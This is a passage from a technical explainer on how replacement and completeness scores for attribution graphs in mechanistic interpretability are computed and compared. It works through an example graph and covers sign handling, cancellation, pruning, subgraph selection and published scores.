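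Completeness scores are hard to compare between models for the same reason. Zhuo and colleagues' best CLT has a replacement score of 0.617, close to the 0.61 in Ameisen and colleagues' example, but its completeness score is 0.90 rather than 0.80. By the formula, its paths are about twice as long. Its model also has 36 layers rather than 18, though one prompt is too few to show that depth is the cause. The higher completeness score clearly doesn't mean that more of the output traces back to the prompt.

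### Differences between the definition and the code

Programs can follow the published definitions and still compute different numbers under the same name. The replacement score is fairly unlikely to differ, since it only requires adding up the embeddings' influence. The completeness score is an average, and its value depends on which nodes the average includes.

Embedding and error nodes are the main risk. They have no inputs, so Zhuo and colleagues leave them out. But a program may compute $f_v$ for every row of the matrix as 1 minus the error nodes' share. The rows of embedding and error nodes contain only zeros, so this gives them a perfect $f_v$ of 1. Their weights add up to 1, which increases the denominator from $\ell$ to $\ell + 1$:

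$$C' = 1 - \frac{1 - R}{\ell + 1}$$

An error node would then count as fully explained. $C'$ is higher than $C$ whenever the errors have any influence, and it is never below 0.5. If a graph's output came entirely from error nodes in a single step, the graph would score 0.5 instead of 0.

A program could also leave out the output node. Ameisen and colleagues weight each node by its influence on the logits and don't mention the logit's own weight, and $B$ by itself gives it a weight of zero. The formula that links the two scores then no longer holds. The worked example distinguishes these versions:

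| Nodes in the average | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Features and output (Zhuo and colleagues' definition) | 0.7375 |
| Features only | 0.775 |
| All nodes | 0.825 |

Ameisen and colleagues' published scores can't come from an average over all nodes. If they did, $\ell + 1$ would be 1.95 for the CLT example, which makes the mean path length 0.95, but every path has at least one edge. Rounding in the scores could raise the length to 1.03 at most. Even at that length, almost all the influence would reach the output without passing through any feature, which doesn't fit their graphs.

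The question matters more for circuit-tracer, because many researchers get their scores from it. Hanna and colleagues mention the replacement score in their paper on the library but give no formula for completeness. If the code averages over all nodes, its completeness scores are higher than the definition gives and can't be compared with those of Ameisen and colleagues or Zhuo and colleagues. Running the worked example through the scoring function would show whether it does.

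The difference could be large. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, give scores from Neuronpedia, a website that lets users build graphs with circuit-tracer. For a hand-picked part of a graph for the Dallas prompt, completeness is 0.70 and replacement 0.30. They describe completeness as covering the incoming edges of "all nodes", which doesn't settle the matter, because embedding and error nodes have no incoming edges but could still be in the average. If they are, one can recover the score under the original definition from the two published numbers:

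$$1 - C = \frac{(1 - R)(1 - C')}{(1 - R) - (1 - C')}$$

This gives about 0.48 instead of 0.70. For a larger part of the graph, which Birardi and Paulo selected automatically, replacement is 0.53, and completeness would be about 0.73 instead of 0.83.

An average over all rows would be even less accurate for graphs that are only partly built, which can happen with long prompts. Features whose inputs were not computed also have empty rows, so they would get a perfect $f_v$ instead of counting as errors. If F1 were one of these features in the worked example, the definition would give a replacement score of 0.10 and a completeness score of 0.40. Code that averaged over every row and still treated F1 as an ordinary feature would give a completeness score of 0.84.

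## What happens when positive and negative effects cancel?

The scores so far use the absolute values of edges, so a feature that lowers the output's logit has as much influence as one that raises it by the same amount. Ameisen and colleagues also allow clamping, which sets every negative edge to zero before normalizing. In the worked example, the replacement score is 0.475 with absolute values and 0.795 with clamping.

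### Absolute values or clamping

Clamping deletes two edges from the example, −2 into F2 and −3 into T. Both come from the error node R2, which therefore loses all its influence. The remaining inputs divide up each node as follows:

| Target | Remaining inputs | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | +3 from E, +1 from R1 | 3/4, 1/4 |
| F2 | +6 from F1, +2 from E | 3/4, 1/4 |
| T | +5 from F2, +2 from F1 | 5/7, 2/7 |

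F2 now has an influence of 5/7 on T, and F1 has 2/7 + (5/7 × 3/4) = 23/28. E's influence is (23/28 × 3/4) + (5/7 × 1/4) = 89/112, or 0.795. Completeness rises too, from 0.74 to 0.92.

Clamping can also lower the score. At a single node, the errors' share of the input under absolute values is a weighted average of their share of the positive input and their share of the negative input. Clamping keeps only the positive share, so it lowers the score if that share is the larger of the two. Suppose an output gets +6 and −2 from two embeddings and +2 from an error node. The error share is 2/10 with absolute values and 2/8 with clamping, so the replacement score falls from 0.80 to 0.75. In deeper graphs, deleting a negative edge that starts at a feature has much the same effect as deleting one that starts at an error node if the feature gets most of its own input from errors.

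A node whose inputs are all negative has no inputs left after clamping. An active feature in Ameisen and colleagues' CLTs always has some positive input, because its inputs must add up to more than a positive threshold. Transcoders with bias terms don't guarantee this. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, which uses clamping and transcoders with such biases, stops tracing at any node without positive inputs. Influence that stops there belongs to neither an embedding nor an error node, so the two totals no longer add up to 1. Anyone computing the scores would have to decide how to count this influence.

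Zhuo and colleagues define their scores with absolute values, and Ameisen and colleagues' pruning code also uses absolute values, so the two groups' published scores are probably comparable in this respect.

### Why inhibition should count

A model may reach an answer partly by suppressing the alternatives, and clamping removes that part of the mechanism. *DifFRACT* gives an example from the image generator FLUX.1[schnell], where the graph for a "cat" feature has negative edges from a text feature active on the word "dog". This suggests that the text feature keeps cats out of pictures of dogs.

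*DifFRACT* tested this on 36 images generated from prompts that asked for a dog. Inverting the suppressor alone never produced a cat. Suppressing the dog features alone removed most of the dogs but produced only one cat. Doing both turned the dog into a cat in 36.1% of the images, even with weaker suppression of the dog features. Because the suppression strength also changed, the experiment doesn't fully isolate the suppressor's contribution, as *DifFRACT* acknowledges, but it is still evidence that the negative edges describe something the model does.

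Inhibition can also support an output. If feature A inhibits feature B, and B inhibits the output, then A raises the output through a path with two negative edges. Absolute values keep this path, while clamping deletes both of its edges.

But absolute values lose the direction of each effect. In another *DifFRACT* example, the prompt is for a white stop sign and the model tends to draw a red one. Features active on "stop sign" raise the feature for red, and features for the requested white lower it. Both groups count as influencing red, and the influence values don't show that their effects are opposed. The edges of the graph still have signs, but the scores don't use them. An error node that works against the output lowers the replacement score just as much as one that supports it.

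Ameisen and colleagues compared influence with the effects of removing features. For effects on later features, they took absolute values of the changes because influence has no sign. Repeating this comparison with both versions of influence would show which one predicts the changes better, and that could help decide between the treatments.

The closest evidence comes from circuit discovery, which looks for a small set of a model's internal connections, or edges, that can perform a task. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) use edge scores that are positive if an edge helps the model's performance and negative if it hurts. One of their aims is to find a circuit that performs neither better nor worse than the full model. The standard method ranks edges by absolute score, and they observed that it can select too many negative edges. Their alternative fills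 a fixed fraction of the circuit with the most positive edges and chooses the rest by absolute score.

On validation data, the alternative brought the circuit closer to the full model in three of six combinations of model and task, and took it further away in the other three. The largest gain was for GPT-2 on a task about who receives an object, where the distance fell from 0.041 to 0.022. Nikankin and colleagues chose the fraction of positive edges separately for each combination, which favours their method. The evidence also applies only loosely to attribution graphs, because Nikankin and colleagues' scores measure effects on task performance rather than contributions to a node's value.

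They also found that many edges change sign from one sample to another. Across ten samples of the same task, 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 had both positive and negative scores, as did 6.5% of edges in a Qwen-2.5 model on another task. If edges in attribution graphs behave similarly, clamping would count some connections on one prompt and ignore them on a very similar one.

### A signed version

We can also keep the signs and divide each edge by the node's net input. This gives T the shares that taking absolute values avoided: 1.25 for F2, 0.5 for F1 and −0.75 for R2. F2's net input is 6, and its shares are 1 (F1), 1/3 (E) and −1/3 (R2). Adding up the paths as before gives the last row of this table:

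| Treatment | E | R1 | R2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute values | 0.475 | 0.125 | 0.400 | 1 |
| Clamping | 0.795 | 0.205 | 0 | 1 |
| Signed | 1.729 | 0.438 | −1.167 | 1 |

The embedding E contributes +6.92 to the logit T, and the errors R1 and R2 contribute +1.75 and −4.67, for a total of 4. The embedding therefore contributes about 173% of the logit, and the two errors together contribute about −73%.

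Unlike unsigned influence, these numbers give the change in the logit if we delete a source from the local replacement model and all the features stay active. Without R1 and R2, F1 would fall from 4 to 3, F2 would rise from 6 to 6.5, and T would rise from 4 to 6.92, which is exactly E's contribution. This holds only if each active feature's activation equals its preactivation, as it does in Ameisen and colleagues' CLTs. If a transcoder has bias terms, their constant contributions need their own share.

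The signed version is a poor score. A graph at 173% isn't better explained than one at 100%, and a higher number can just mean that the errors oppose the output more strongly. The random-walk interpretation also fails, because a step can't have a negative probability. The formula that links the two scores still holds algebraically, but here it gives a completeness of 1.18 and a "mean path length" of 4, even though the longest path in the graph has three edges.

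The signed shares are also unstable when a node's net input is close to zero. If R2's edge into T were −6.9 instead of −3, T's value would be 0.1. E would still contribute 6.92, but that would be 6,917% of the total, and the errors would contribute −6,817%.

Even a signed value of exactly 100% can hide large errors. Suppose a feature gets +4 from an embedding and +4 from an error node, and passes +8 to the output. The same error node also has a direct edge of −4 to the output, whose value is therefore 4. The error's two paths cancel, so deleting the error leaves the output at 4. The three treatments give this graph very different replacement scores:

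- **Absolute values:** 0.33, because both of the error's paths count against the graph.
- **Clamping:** 0.50, because only the path through the feature counts.
- **Signed:** 1.00, because the error has no net effect.

The signed result correctly shows what the output's value depends on. But half of the feature's input is unreadable, and so is the direct effect that offsets it. A reader of the graph couldn't explain why the feature is as active as it is. Absolute values are better for measuring how much of the mechanism is readable, as long as the result isn't mistaken for the share of the logit that the features produce.

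### Relevance-conserving attribution

Signed decompositions are older than attribution graphs. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for explaining neural network outputs, starts with the output's value and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit divides the share it receives, called its relevance, among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, so the total relevance is the same in every layer. *RelP* (2025), which uses the method to find circuits in language models, calls this relevance conservation. The signed calculation above follows the same principle, except that edges in an attribution graph can skip layers.

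*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses RelP to build graphs from a model's own MLP neurons. It treats nonlinear functions as constant multipliers, fixed at their values on the prompt, and doesn't trace how attention patterns are computed. It also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two signals. Otherwise each signal would get credit for the whole product, and the total would double. This gives each neuron a signed contribution to each likely output token.

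*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) adds up the signed credit that reaches each input token and divides by the total positive credit rather than the net total, so a token that lowered the target gets a negative score. Applying this to the sources in the worked example gives E 0.80, R1 0.20 and R2 −0.54. If the target's value is positive, every score lies between −1 and 1, because the negative credit can't exceed the positive credit. A signed replacement score could similarly report the positive and negative parts separately. In the example, it would show that the errors mostly lower the output.

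### The conservation check in *DifFRACT*

*DifFRACT* uses the signed sum to check whether its graphs are intact. Each of its graphs explains the preactivation $h^*$ of one feature rather than an output of the model. After subtracting $b^*$, which collects the constant contributions such as biases, the edges into that feature should add up to the rest. The relative error is

$$\delta = \frac{\left|\sum_s A_{s \to f^*} - (h^* - b^*)\right|}{|h^* - b^*|}$$

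where $f^*$ is the feature and the sum covers all its sources, including error nodes. With exact arithmetic and no missing edges, $\delta$ would be zero. It isn't zero in practice mainly because *DifFRACT* drops edges smaller than 0.001. Rounding has little effect, since repeating the calculation for four targets at higher numerical precision changed $\delta$ by at most 0.35 percentage points.

*DifFRACT* describes this residual as a measure of graph completeness, but the completeness score measures something different. The sum includes error nodes, so a low $\delta$ means only that the graph has lost little of the input, whether or not that input is readable.

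The residuals before pruning differ widely between three image generators:

| Model | Mean $\delta$ | Median $\delta$ | Median of $\lvert h^* - b^* \rvert$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1[schnell], image features | 7.9% | 6.5% | 50.5 |
| FLUX.1[dev] | 25.1% | 20.3% | 11.8 |
| SD3.5-medium | 60.6% | 42.6% | 1.8 |

Most of the difference comes from the denominator, $|h^* - b^*|$, which is the value to be explained. The median amount missing is 2.55 in FLUX.1[dev] graphs and 3.10 in FLUX.1[schnell] graphs. But the value to be explained is only about a quarter as large in FLUX.1[dev], so the relative error $\delta$ is about three times as large. In SD3.5-medium, $|h^* - b^*|$ is below 2 in 45 of the 80 graphs, so even a gap of less than one unit gives a large percentage error. The median $\delta$ of the other 35 graphs is 26.5%.

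However, the denominator only partly explains these percentages. SD3.5-medium's feature activations are about ten times smaller than those of the FLUX models, so a fixed cutoff of 0.001 probably removes a larger share of the features' input. Large positive and negative inputs can also cancel, leaving a target with a small net value. The missing edges may then be a tiny part of the total magnitude. Dividing the gap by the sum of the absolute edges would distinguish these cases.

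Removing more edges usually increases $\delta$, but can reduce it if the effects of the removed edges have the opposite sign to the existing gap and offset it. In SD3.5-medium, pruning lowered the median $\delta$ from 42.6% to 41.1%, although the pruned graphs contain less of the computation.

*DifFRACT* also uses the signed sum to divide the target's value among its direct inputs. On average over 86 FLUX.1[schnell] graphs, features supply 61.6%, error nodes 19.3% and input embeddings 9.5%. Edges below the cutoff and pruned edges account for the rest. Errors supply 3.5% for target features in the part of the model that processes text, compared with 30.1% for those in the part that processes the image. The error nodes here also include features whose inputs *DifFRACT* didn't compute. These figures cover only the last step into the target, so they aren't replacement scores. A feature counted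 in the 61.6% may itself depend on errors further back.

### Unsigned scores depend on grouping

Unsigned scores also depend on how finely the graph divides up contributions. Ameisen and colleagues don't discuss this effect, but it follows from their definitions. Suppose a node gets +10 from one feature, −8 from another and +2 from an error node:

| Nodes in the graph | Error share, absolute values | Error share, clamping | Error share, signed |
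|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate features | 2/20 = 10% | 2/12 = 17% | 2/4 = 50% |
| Features merged into one (+2) | 2/4 = 50% | 2/4 = 50% | 2/4 = 50% |

The computation is the same in both rows, and the node's value is 4 in both. Merging the features lets their contributions cancel before we take the absolute value, so their absolute total falls from 18 to 2. Merging contributions can never increase their absolute total, and it leaves the total unchanged only if they all have the same sign.

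In an attribution graph, each active feature is a separate node, so a feature at +10 and one at −8 count as 18. An error node combines everything the transcoder missed at one layer and position, so positive and negative effects within it cancel before measurement. If the error of +2 consisted of two missing concepts that contributed +7 and −5, counting them separately would raise the error share from 10% (2/20) to 40% (12/30).

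Cancellation within an error node can make a dictionary look much more accurate than it is. For example, an MLP layer might affect a later feature through two concepts, one contributing +10 and the other −8. If the transcoder has a feature for each concept but reproduces both at only 90% of their strength, the features contribute +9 and −7.2. The error node contributes the missing +1 and −0.8, which add up to +0.2. This is 10% of the signed input (0.2/2), matching the tenth of each concept that the transcoder misses, but only 1.2% of the absolute input (0.2/16.4).

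The difference in grouping therefore favours graphs with many active features if the additional features have opposing effects. Suppose a target gets +2 from a feature and +2 from an error node, so the error share is 50%. A denser dictionary might replace that feature with twelve that contribute +1 each and ten that contribute −1 each. The target still gets +2 from features, but their absolute values sum to 22, so the error share falls to 2/24, or 8%. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that having more active features helped one of their CLTs because the extra features gave influence more paths to follow. Cancellation among those features could contribute to such an effect without improving the explanation.

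CLTs and PLTs also group contributions differently. A CLT feature's edge to a later node adds up the effects of everything the feature writes, so effects with opposite signs cancel within the edge. In a PLT graph, features in different layers remain separate nodes, so similar opposing effects would each count in full. By itself, this difference would lower the CLT's score relative to the PLTs', so it can't explain why CLTs have higher replacement scores.

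*DifFRACT* merges nodes because its image graphs would otherwise have around 10,000. It sums each feature's edges over all positions in the image or text, and does the same for the errors in each layer. This preserves the signed total, but a feature that raises the target at one position and lowers it at another ends up with a small edge. *DifFRACT* reports that such cancellation didn't appear to be the limiting factor for the targets it studied. It nevertheless merges positions only after building the graph, because a feature whose contributions cancel might otherwise be left out.

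Researchers also group features by hand into "supernodes" that seem to play the same role. Arora and colleagues automated this step and often found neurons that respond to similar inputs but have opposite effects on the output. They try to put such neurons in separate groups, because amplifying or suppressing a mixed group would have a weaker effect. When they sorted neurons into 16 groups with a standard clustering method, 14.4% of the pairs within a group had opposite effects on every output token. Their own method reduced this to 0.1%. Opposing units with similar inputs seem to be common, at least among neurons, so a score computed on a grouped graph would depend on whether the grouping separates them.

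Two calculations would show how much cancellation affects a particular graph. The first divides the absolute value of each node's net input by the sum of its inputs' absolute values, which gives 1 for F1, 0.6 for F2 and 0.4 for T in the worked example. If the ratio is 1 for every node, no inputs cancel. If all the edges are positive, the three treatments give the same scores. The second calculation adds up the feature contributions from each layer and position before taking absolute values, so that features are treated the same way as errors. For a CLT, this means splitting each feature's edge by the layer it writes to. A large drop in the score would indicate that much of the credit for features came from contributions that cancel one another.

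## How do pruning and the choice of subgraph change the scores?

Even a short prompt can produce an attribution graph with millions of edges, so researchers remove most of the nodes and edges before reading it, and often then pick out a few dozen features by hand. Whatever they leave out has to count as unexplained, because otherwise they could give any graph a perfect score by removing its error nodes. The same dictionary can therefore get different scores on the same prompt, depending on how much of the graph researchers keep.

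### The pruning algorithm

Ameisen and colleagues prune the nodes first and then the edges:

1. Compute each node's influence on the output and rank the nodes. Keep nodes from the top of the ranking until they hold about 80% of the sum of all the influences.
2. Normalize the inputs of the remaining nodes again, so that they add up to 1 without the removed nodes. Score each edge by multiplying its share of the target's input by the target's own influence, which gives the proportion of random walks that take that edge. Keep the highest-scoring edges until they hold about 98% of the total.

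Pruning typically leaves about one node in 10 and one edge in 500, which can still be hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues chose the pruning thresholds by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph readable, and they call the choice arbitrary.

In the worked example, F1 and F2 each have an influence of 0.5, E has 0.475, R2 has 0.4 and R1 has 0.125, for a total of 2. The top three nodes account for 74% of the total, and adding R2 raises this to 94%. Ameisen and colleagues' pseudocode stops adding nodes before their share passes the threshold, so it removes R2. Hanna and Ameisen describe keeping the smallest set that reaches the threshold, which would include R2. The two rules differ by only one node, even in a graph with thousands. Taken literally, the pseudocode also removes the output node, which is a more serious problem. An output node has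 no influence on itself, so it ranks last, and a working implementation has to exempt it.

The 80% is a share of the steps in the random walks, not a share of the walks. Every step lands on one node, so the influences of all the nodes add up to the mean path length, the average number of steps per walk. If that length is 4, the nodes that make up the bottom 20% receive 0.8 steps per walk. In the worst case, 80% of the walks run into a removed node. The real figure is lower because some walks pass through several removed nodes and some removed nodes are error nodes, where the walk would have ended anyway. Still, the replacement score is a share of walks, so it can fall by much more than 20 percentage points.

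### Scoring a pruned graph

The stricter rule prunes both error nodes, R1 and R2, from the worked example. A program that treated the four remaining nodes as a complete graph would give it 1.0 on both scores. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by counting removed nodes as errors. R1 and R2 already counted as errors, so the scores stay at 0.475 and 0.74.

They show the effect of the threshold using the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". The last column, calculated from their figures, is the completeness lost per node removed since the row above.

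| Pruning threshold | Nodes | Completeness | Loss per removed node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 | |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 | 0.0004 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 | 0.0016 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 | 0.0043 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 137 barely lowers the scores. By the last row, each removed node lowers them about ten times as much as in the first cut, because no unimportant nodes are left to remove.

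Completeness is 0.07 to 0.12 below the threshold in every row. This is roughly as expected, since completeness is also a share of steps. At a threshold of 0.8, the remaining nodes receive 80% of the steps, and some of those nodes are error nodes. The completeness score of a pruned graph therefore depends heavily on the threshold, and two such scores are comparable only if their thresholds match.

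Ameisen and colleagues give no replacement scores for these four graphs, but we can roughly estimate them from the formula that links replacement and completeness. If the mean path length were 2 in all four graphs, the replacement score would fall from 0.74 in the first row to 0.16 in the last. The actual fall is probably smaller, because pruning also shortens the paths.

Pruning thresholds differ in practice. The command-line version of circuit-tracer, by Hanna and colleagues, defaults to 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges. The example code in their paper on the library lowers the edge threshold to 0.95, and Birardi and Paulo used 0.85.

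### Separate and merged errors

The simplest way to count a removed feature as an error is to keep it in the calculation as a separate node and end any walk that reaches it. Pruning can then never raise either score, because walks only get shorter and more of them end at an error.

In their 2025 review of the method, Lindsey and colleagues instead add each removed feature's output to the error node at the same layer and position. They do this before taking absolute values, so effects with opposite signs can cancel.

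Suppose F1 and R2 in the worked example belong to the same layer and position, and we remove F1. Their edges into F2, +6 and −2, merge into +4. Their edges into T, +2 and −3, merge into −1.

| Treatment of F1 | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 0.475 | 0.74 |
| Removed, counted as a separate error | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Removed, merged with R2 | 0.28 | 0.61 |

With merging, removing a feature can raise the score. Suppose an output gets +2 from an embedding, +2 from a feature that depends only on that embedding, and −2 from the error node in the feature's layer. The replacement score is 4/6, or 0.67. If we remove the feature by merging it into the error node, their contributions cancel. The embedding is then the only input left, and the score rises to 1.0.

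Merging can still be justified because it treats a removed feature like a concept the dictionary never learned, whose effects already cancel against others inside the error node. But merging makes a pruned graph hard to compare with the full one, since the score may have changed through cancellation as well as through the loss of features.

### Sparsity from training or from pruning

A graph can be small because the dictionary has few active features or because someone pruned it. Lindsey and colleagues tested which is better on GPT-2 Small. They trained several types of transcoder on 100 million tokens each and measured replacement scores on 260 chosen prompts. GPT-2 has an unusually large activation on the first token of any text, which distorts the scores, so they put an extra token in front of each prompt and left it out of the attribution.

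Lindsey and colleagues tested CLTs of a single design that differed in L0, the average number of active features per token. They pruned each CLT's graphs at a range of thresholds and compared graphs that ended up equally sparse. A dictionary trained to the desired sparsity and left unpruned did worse than a denser one pruned to the same size. Very heavy pruning of a very dense dictionary also did worse. They estimate that the best L0 is about 5–10 times the number of features wanted in the final graph. For a graph with 20 features per token, that means training a dictionary with an L0 of 100 to 200 and then pruning.

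They don't explain the result, but a likely reason is that pruning uses information that isn't available during training. Training selects active features by how well they reconstruct the MLP outputs, regardless of what the model goes on to predict. Pruning starts from one output and can drop a feature that is important for reconstruction but irrelevant to that output. This advantage is limited when a dictionary spreads each effect over many weak features, because a small selection of them can't carry much of the influence.

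The advice fits what Ameisen and colleagues were already doing. Their largest CLT on the 18-layer model has an L0 of 88, and their default pruning removes about nine in ten nodes, so they are near the upper end of the recommended range.

The exact ratio is less certain, because Lindsey and colleagues scored the pruned graphs by merging removed features into the error nodes. The more features are merged, the more can cancel, so counting them separately might favour less pruning. The experiment also measured only the replacement score, not whether the features of the denser dictionaries are as easy to interpret.

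### Graphs that are only partly traced

The partial graphs that Ameisen and colleagues build for long prompts also score lower, because unexplored features, whose inputs have not been computed, count as errors.

Exploring a node can only raise the replacement score. Walks that used to stop at that node now continue, and some of them reach an embedding. The score of a partial graph is therefore a lower bound on the score of the full graph. There is also an upper bound, which we get by assuming that every walk that stopped at an unexplored feature would have reached an embedding. If $U$ is the share of walks that stop at unexplored features,

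$$R_{partial} \le R_{full} \le R_{partial} + U$$

If F1 is unexplored in the worked example, the partial score is 0.10 and $U$ is 0.5, so the full score must lie between 0.10 and 0.60. It is 0.475. Publishing $U$ with the score would let readers see how much of the apparent error comes from unexplored nodes.

The effect of circuit-tracer's default limit of 7,500 features depends on the length of the prompt. At 360 active features per token, as in Zhuo and colleagues' CLT, the limit covers every active feature on a prompt of about 20 tokens. At 88 per token, it covers about 85 tokens. Beyond these lengths the limit lowers the score, so long prompts will tend to score worse than short ones even if the dictionary works equally well on both. The loss may be small, because circuit-tracer explores the most influential features first, and Hanna and Ameisen consider the remaining ones unlikely to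 be important.

### Hand-picked subgraphs

A pruned graph is usually still too large to explain in a few sentences, so researchers select the features that seem to form the mechanism. Neuronpedia lets users pin features to a subgraph and scores the selection. It treats features outside the selection as errors, so the replacement score measures the influence that runs from the prompt to the output through the selected features only. Grouping these features does not change the scores as long as the program calculates them before merging the members of each group.

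Birardi and Paulo's study, first published in November 2025, automates the selection. Their method, probe prompting, works on graphs from the open model Gemma-2-2B and a public CLT with about 2.5 million features:

1. A language model lists the main concepts in the prompt and writes four or five "probe" prompts about them, with a similar sentence structure. For the Dallas prompt, one probe is "A state in the United States is Texas".
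2. The program records how strongly each feature of the graph responds to each token of the probes.
3. Fixed rules give each feature one of four roles. It may detect one particular word, detect a family of related words, represent a relation, or promote a word as the next output.
4. Features with the same role and name form a group, such as "Texas" or "Say (Austin)".

In the Dallas graph, the method put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups. A person had already labelled a graph for the same prompt on Neuronpedia and pinned only 21 features, in five groups. The replacement score is 0.53 for the method's selection and 0.30 for the person's, so selecting about 22 times as many features raised the score by only 0.23.

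Birardi and Paulo then tested whether the groups control the model's answer. For prompts about cities in the other 49 states, they suppressed the features for the original state and amplified the features selected from the Dallas graph. They counted a success if at least one combination of groups changed the model's predicted capital to Austin.

| Features amplified | Successes out of 49 |
|---|---|
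| Automatic selection | 40 |
| Human selection | 38 |
| Random features | 0 |
| Most influential features, about 100 at a time | 6 |

The human selection worked almost as well as the automatic one, despite its much lower replacement score. The most influential features did badly even when their combined influence was higher than the automatic selection's. The test compared only the amplified features, because the suppressed ones always came from the automatic method. Even so, a subgraph's replacement score poorly predicted whether it contained the features that decide the answer.

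This supports Ameisen and colleagues' decision not to score their own hand-picked subgraphs. They deliberately leave out features that are necessary but "boring", such as those that recognise an addition prompt as a maths problem, so a low score would partly reflect this choice. They leave a principled way of separating the interesting parts of a graph from the rest to future work, which they say could compare a family of similar prompts and set aside the features that are active on all of them.

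In experiments on planning, for example, Hanna and Ameisen asked Qwen-3 models to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to output "an" if it is going to output "accountant" next. They selected the features that represent the planned word and measured how much of the influence between the prompt and the output passed through them. The share was small, even for the largest model. Yet setting these features to zero made "an" less likely where it was correct, and multiplying their activations by five greatly increased the probability of "an" on examples the models had got wrong. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that much of the remaining influence passes through features that respond when an article is needed and promote both "a" and "an".

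Their measure counts a path if any selected feature lies on it, whereas a subgraph's replacement score requires every feature on the path to be selected. If we select only F2 in the worked example, the paths from E through F2 have a total strength of 0.325, which is 68% of E's influence. But most of that influence also passes through F1, which isn't selected, so the subgraph's replacement score is only 0.10, from the single path that goes from E to F2 to T. Their measure is useful for judging whether certain features matter, while the replacement score shows how much of the output a reader could trace with those features alone.

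### The choice of target

The scores also depend on which output the graph explains. They average over all the target tokens, so a graph that explains the model's answer well can still get a mediocre score if it explains the other tokens poorly.

On the prompt "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Hanna and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B gave "Austin" a probability of 0.441. The next four tokens were "not", "the", "Texas" and "Fort", with probabilities from 0.077 down to 0.036. Circuit-tracer would use the ten most likely tokens here, since together they have less than 95% of the probability. "Austin" would then have between 53% and 68% of the weight in the score, and the rest would depend on how the model produced the probabilities of other tokens, such as "not" and "the". If the replacement score were 0.6 for "Austin" and 0.4 for every other token, the graph would score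 between 0.51 and 0.54. Zhuo and colleagues' scores don't have this problem, because they use only the most likely token.

Another option is to explain the difference between two logits, which circuit-tracer also supports. This asks why the model preferred one token to another. Edges are linear, so each edge into the new target is the edge into one token minus the edge into the other. Whatever promotes both tokens equally disappears. Suppose a model chooses "an" over "a", and the two logits have these inputs:

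| Source | Edge to "an" | Edge to "a" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature for "an article comes next" | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| Feature for "accountant" | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Error node | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Error share of the input | 13% | 17% | 50% |

The error is a small part of what makes each word likely, but it accounts for half of the preference for "an". If the error node instead contributed +1 to both words, its contributions would cancel in the difference, and the error share would be zero.

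So a graph for a single logit can have a high score mainly because its features explain why an article comes next, while the choice between "a" and "an" depends largely on errors. The relevant score for a question about that choice is the one for the difference between the two logits. Hanna and colleagues don't report scores for logit differences, so it is unclear how much those scores usually differ from the ones for single logits.

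## What scores have been reported?

Few exact replacement and completeness scores are available because several groups published theirs only as curves. The table below lists the main values, most of them from studies described above. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open-source library for training CLTs, adds scores for two small models. A dash means that the source gives no value.

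| Source | Model | Dictionary | L0 | Prompts | Pruned? | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer research model | CLT, 10 million features | 88 | Probably 1 | Probably not | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer research model | PLTs, 10 million features | – | Probably 1 | Probably not | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer research model | CLT | – | 1 | Yes, default | – | 0.70 |
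| Lindsey and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | PLTs with skip connections | – | Probably 260 | Probably not | 0.723 | – |
| Draye and colleagues | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | CLTs | – | – | – | About 0.8 | About 0.95 |
| Draye and colleagues | GPT-2 | CLT | – | 1 | – | 0.77 | – |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | Four CLTs, 1.2 million features each | 289–452 | 100 | No | 0.577–0.617 | 0.889–0.902 |
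| Birardi and Paulo | Gemma-2-2B | CLT, 2.5 million features | – | 1 | Subgraph chosen by a program | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Birardi and Paulo | Gemma-2-2B | CLT, 2.5 million features | – | 1 | Subgraph chosen by hand | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Reported replacement scores range from 0.30 to about 0.8. These scores are poor evidence of which dictionary is best, because the models, prompts and scoring methods also differ.

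### Anthropic's scores for CLTs and PLTs

Ameisen and colleagues averaged both scores over 260 prompts, using unpruned graphs, but they show the averages only in a plot. A small table below the plot lists the values 0.61 and 0.37 and links to a CLT graph and a PLT graph for one prompt. They don't say whether the values are averages or scores for those two graphs.

The scores in the table probably belong to the linked graphs. Ameisen and colleagues present the table to show how graphs with different scores differ in quality, which only makes sense if the scores are those of the graphs. Their table of four pruning thresholds has the same layout, and its node counts clearly describe individual graphs. This isn't conclusive, since they could have put average scores next to an example graph.

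It is also unclear whether the values are from before or after pruning. They are probably from before, even though the linked graphs have the default pruning. Ameisen and colleagues report that pruning generally lowers completeness by 20%. If 0.80 were the score after pruning, the score before it would be about 1.0, whether the 20% means a fifth or 20 percentage points. A score of 1.0 would require error nodes to have no influence, but this CLT has a reconstruction error of about 11.5%.

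If the values do come from one prompt, it appears to be "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", because the linked graphs are named "uspto-telephone". This is standard wording in letters from the US Patent and Trademark Office, so a model may have memorised it. Ameisen and colleagues list it among the prompts they used to develop the method, not in the sample they show from their 260 evaluation prompts. The gap between CLTs and PLTs could be larger or smaller on other text.

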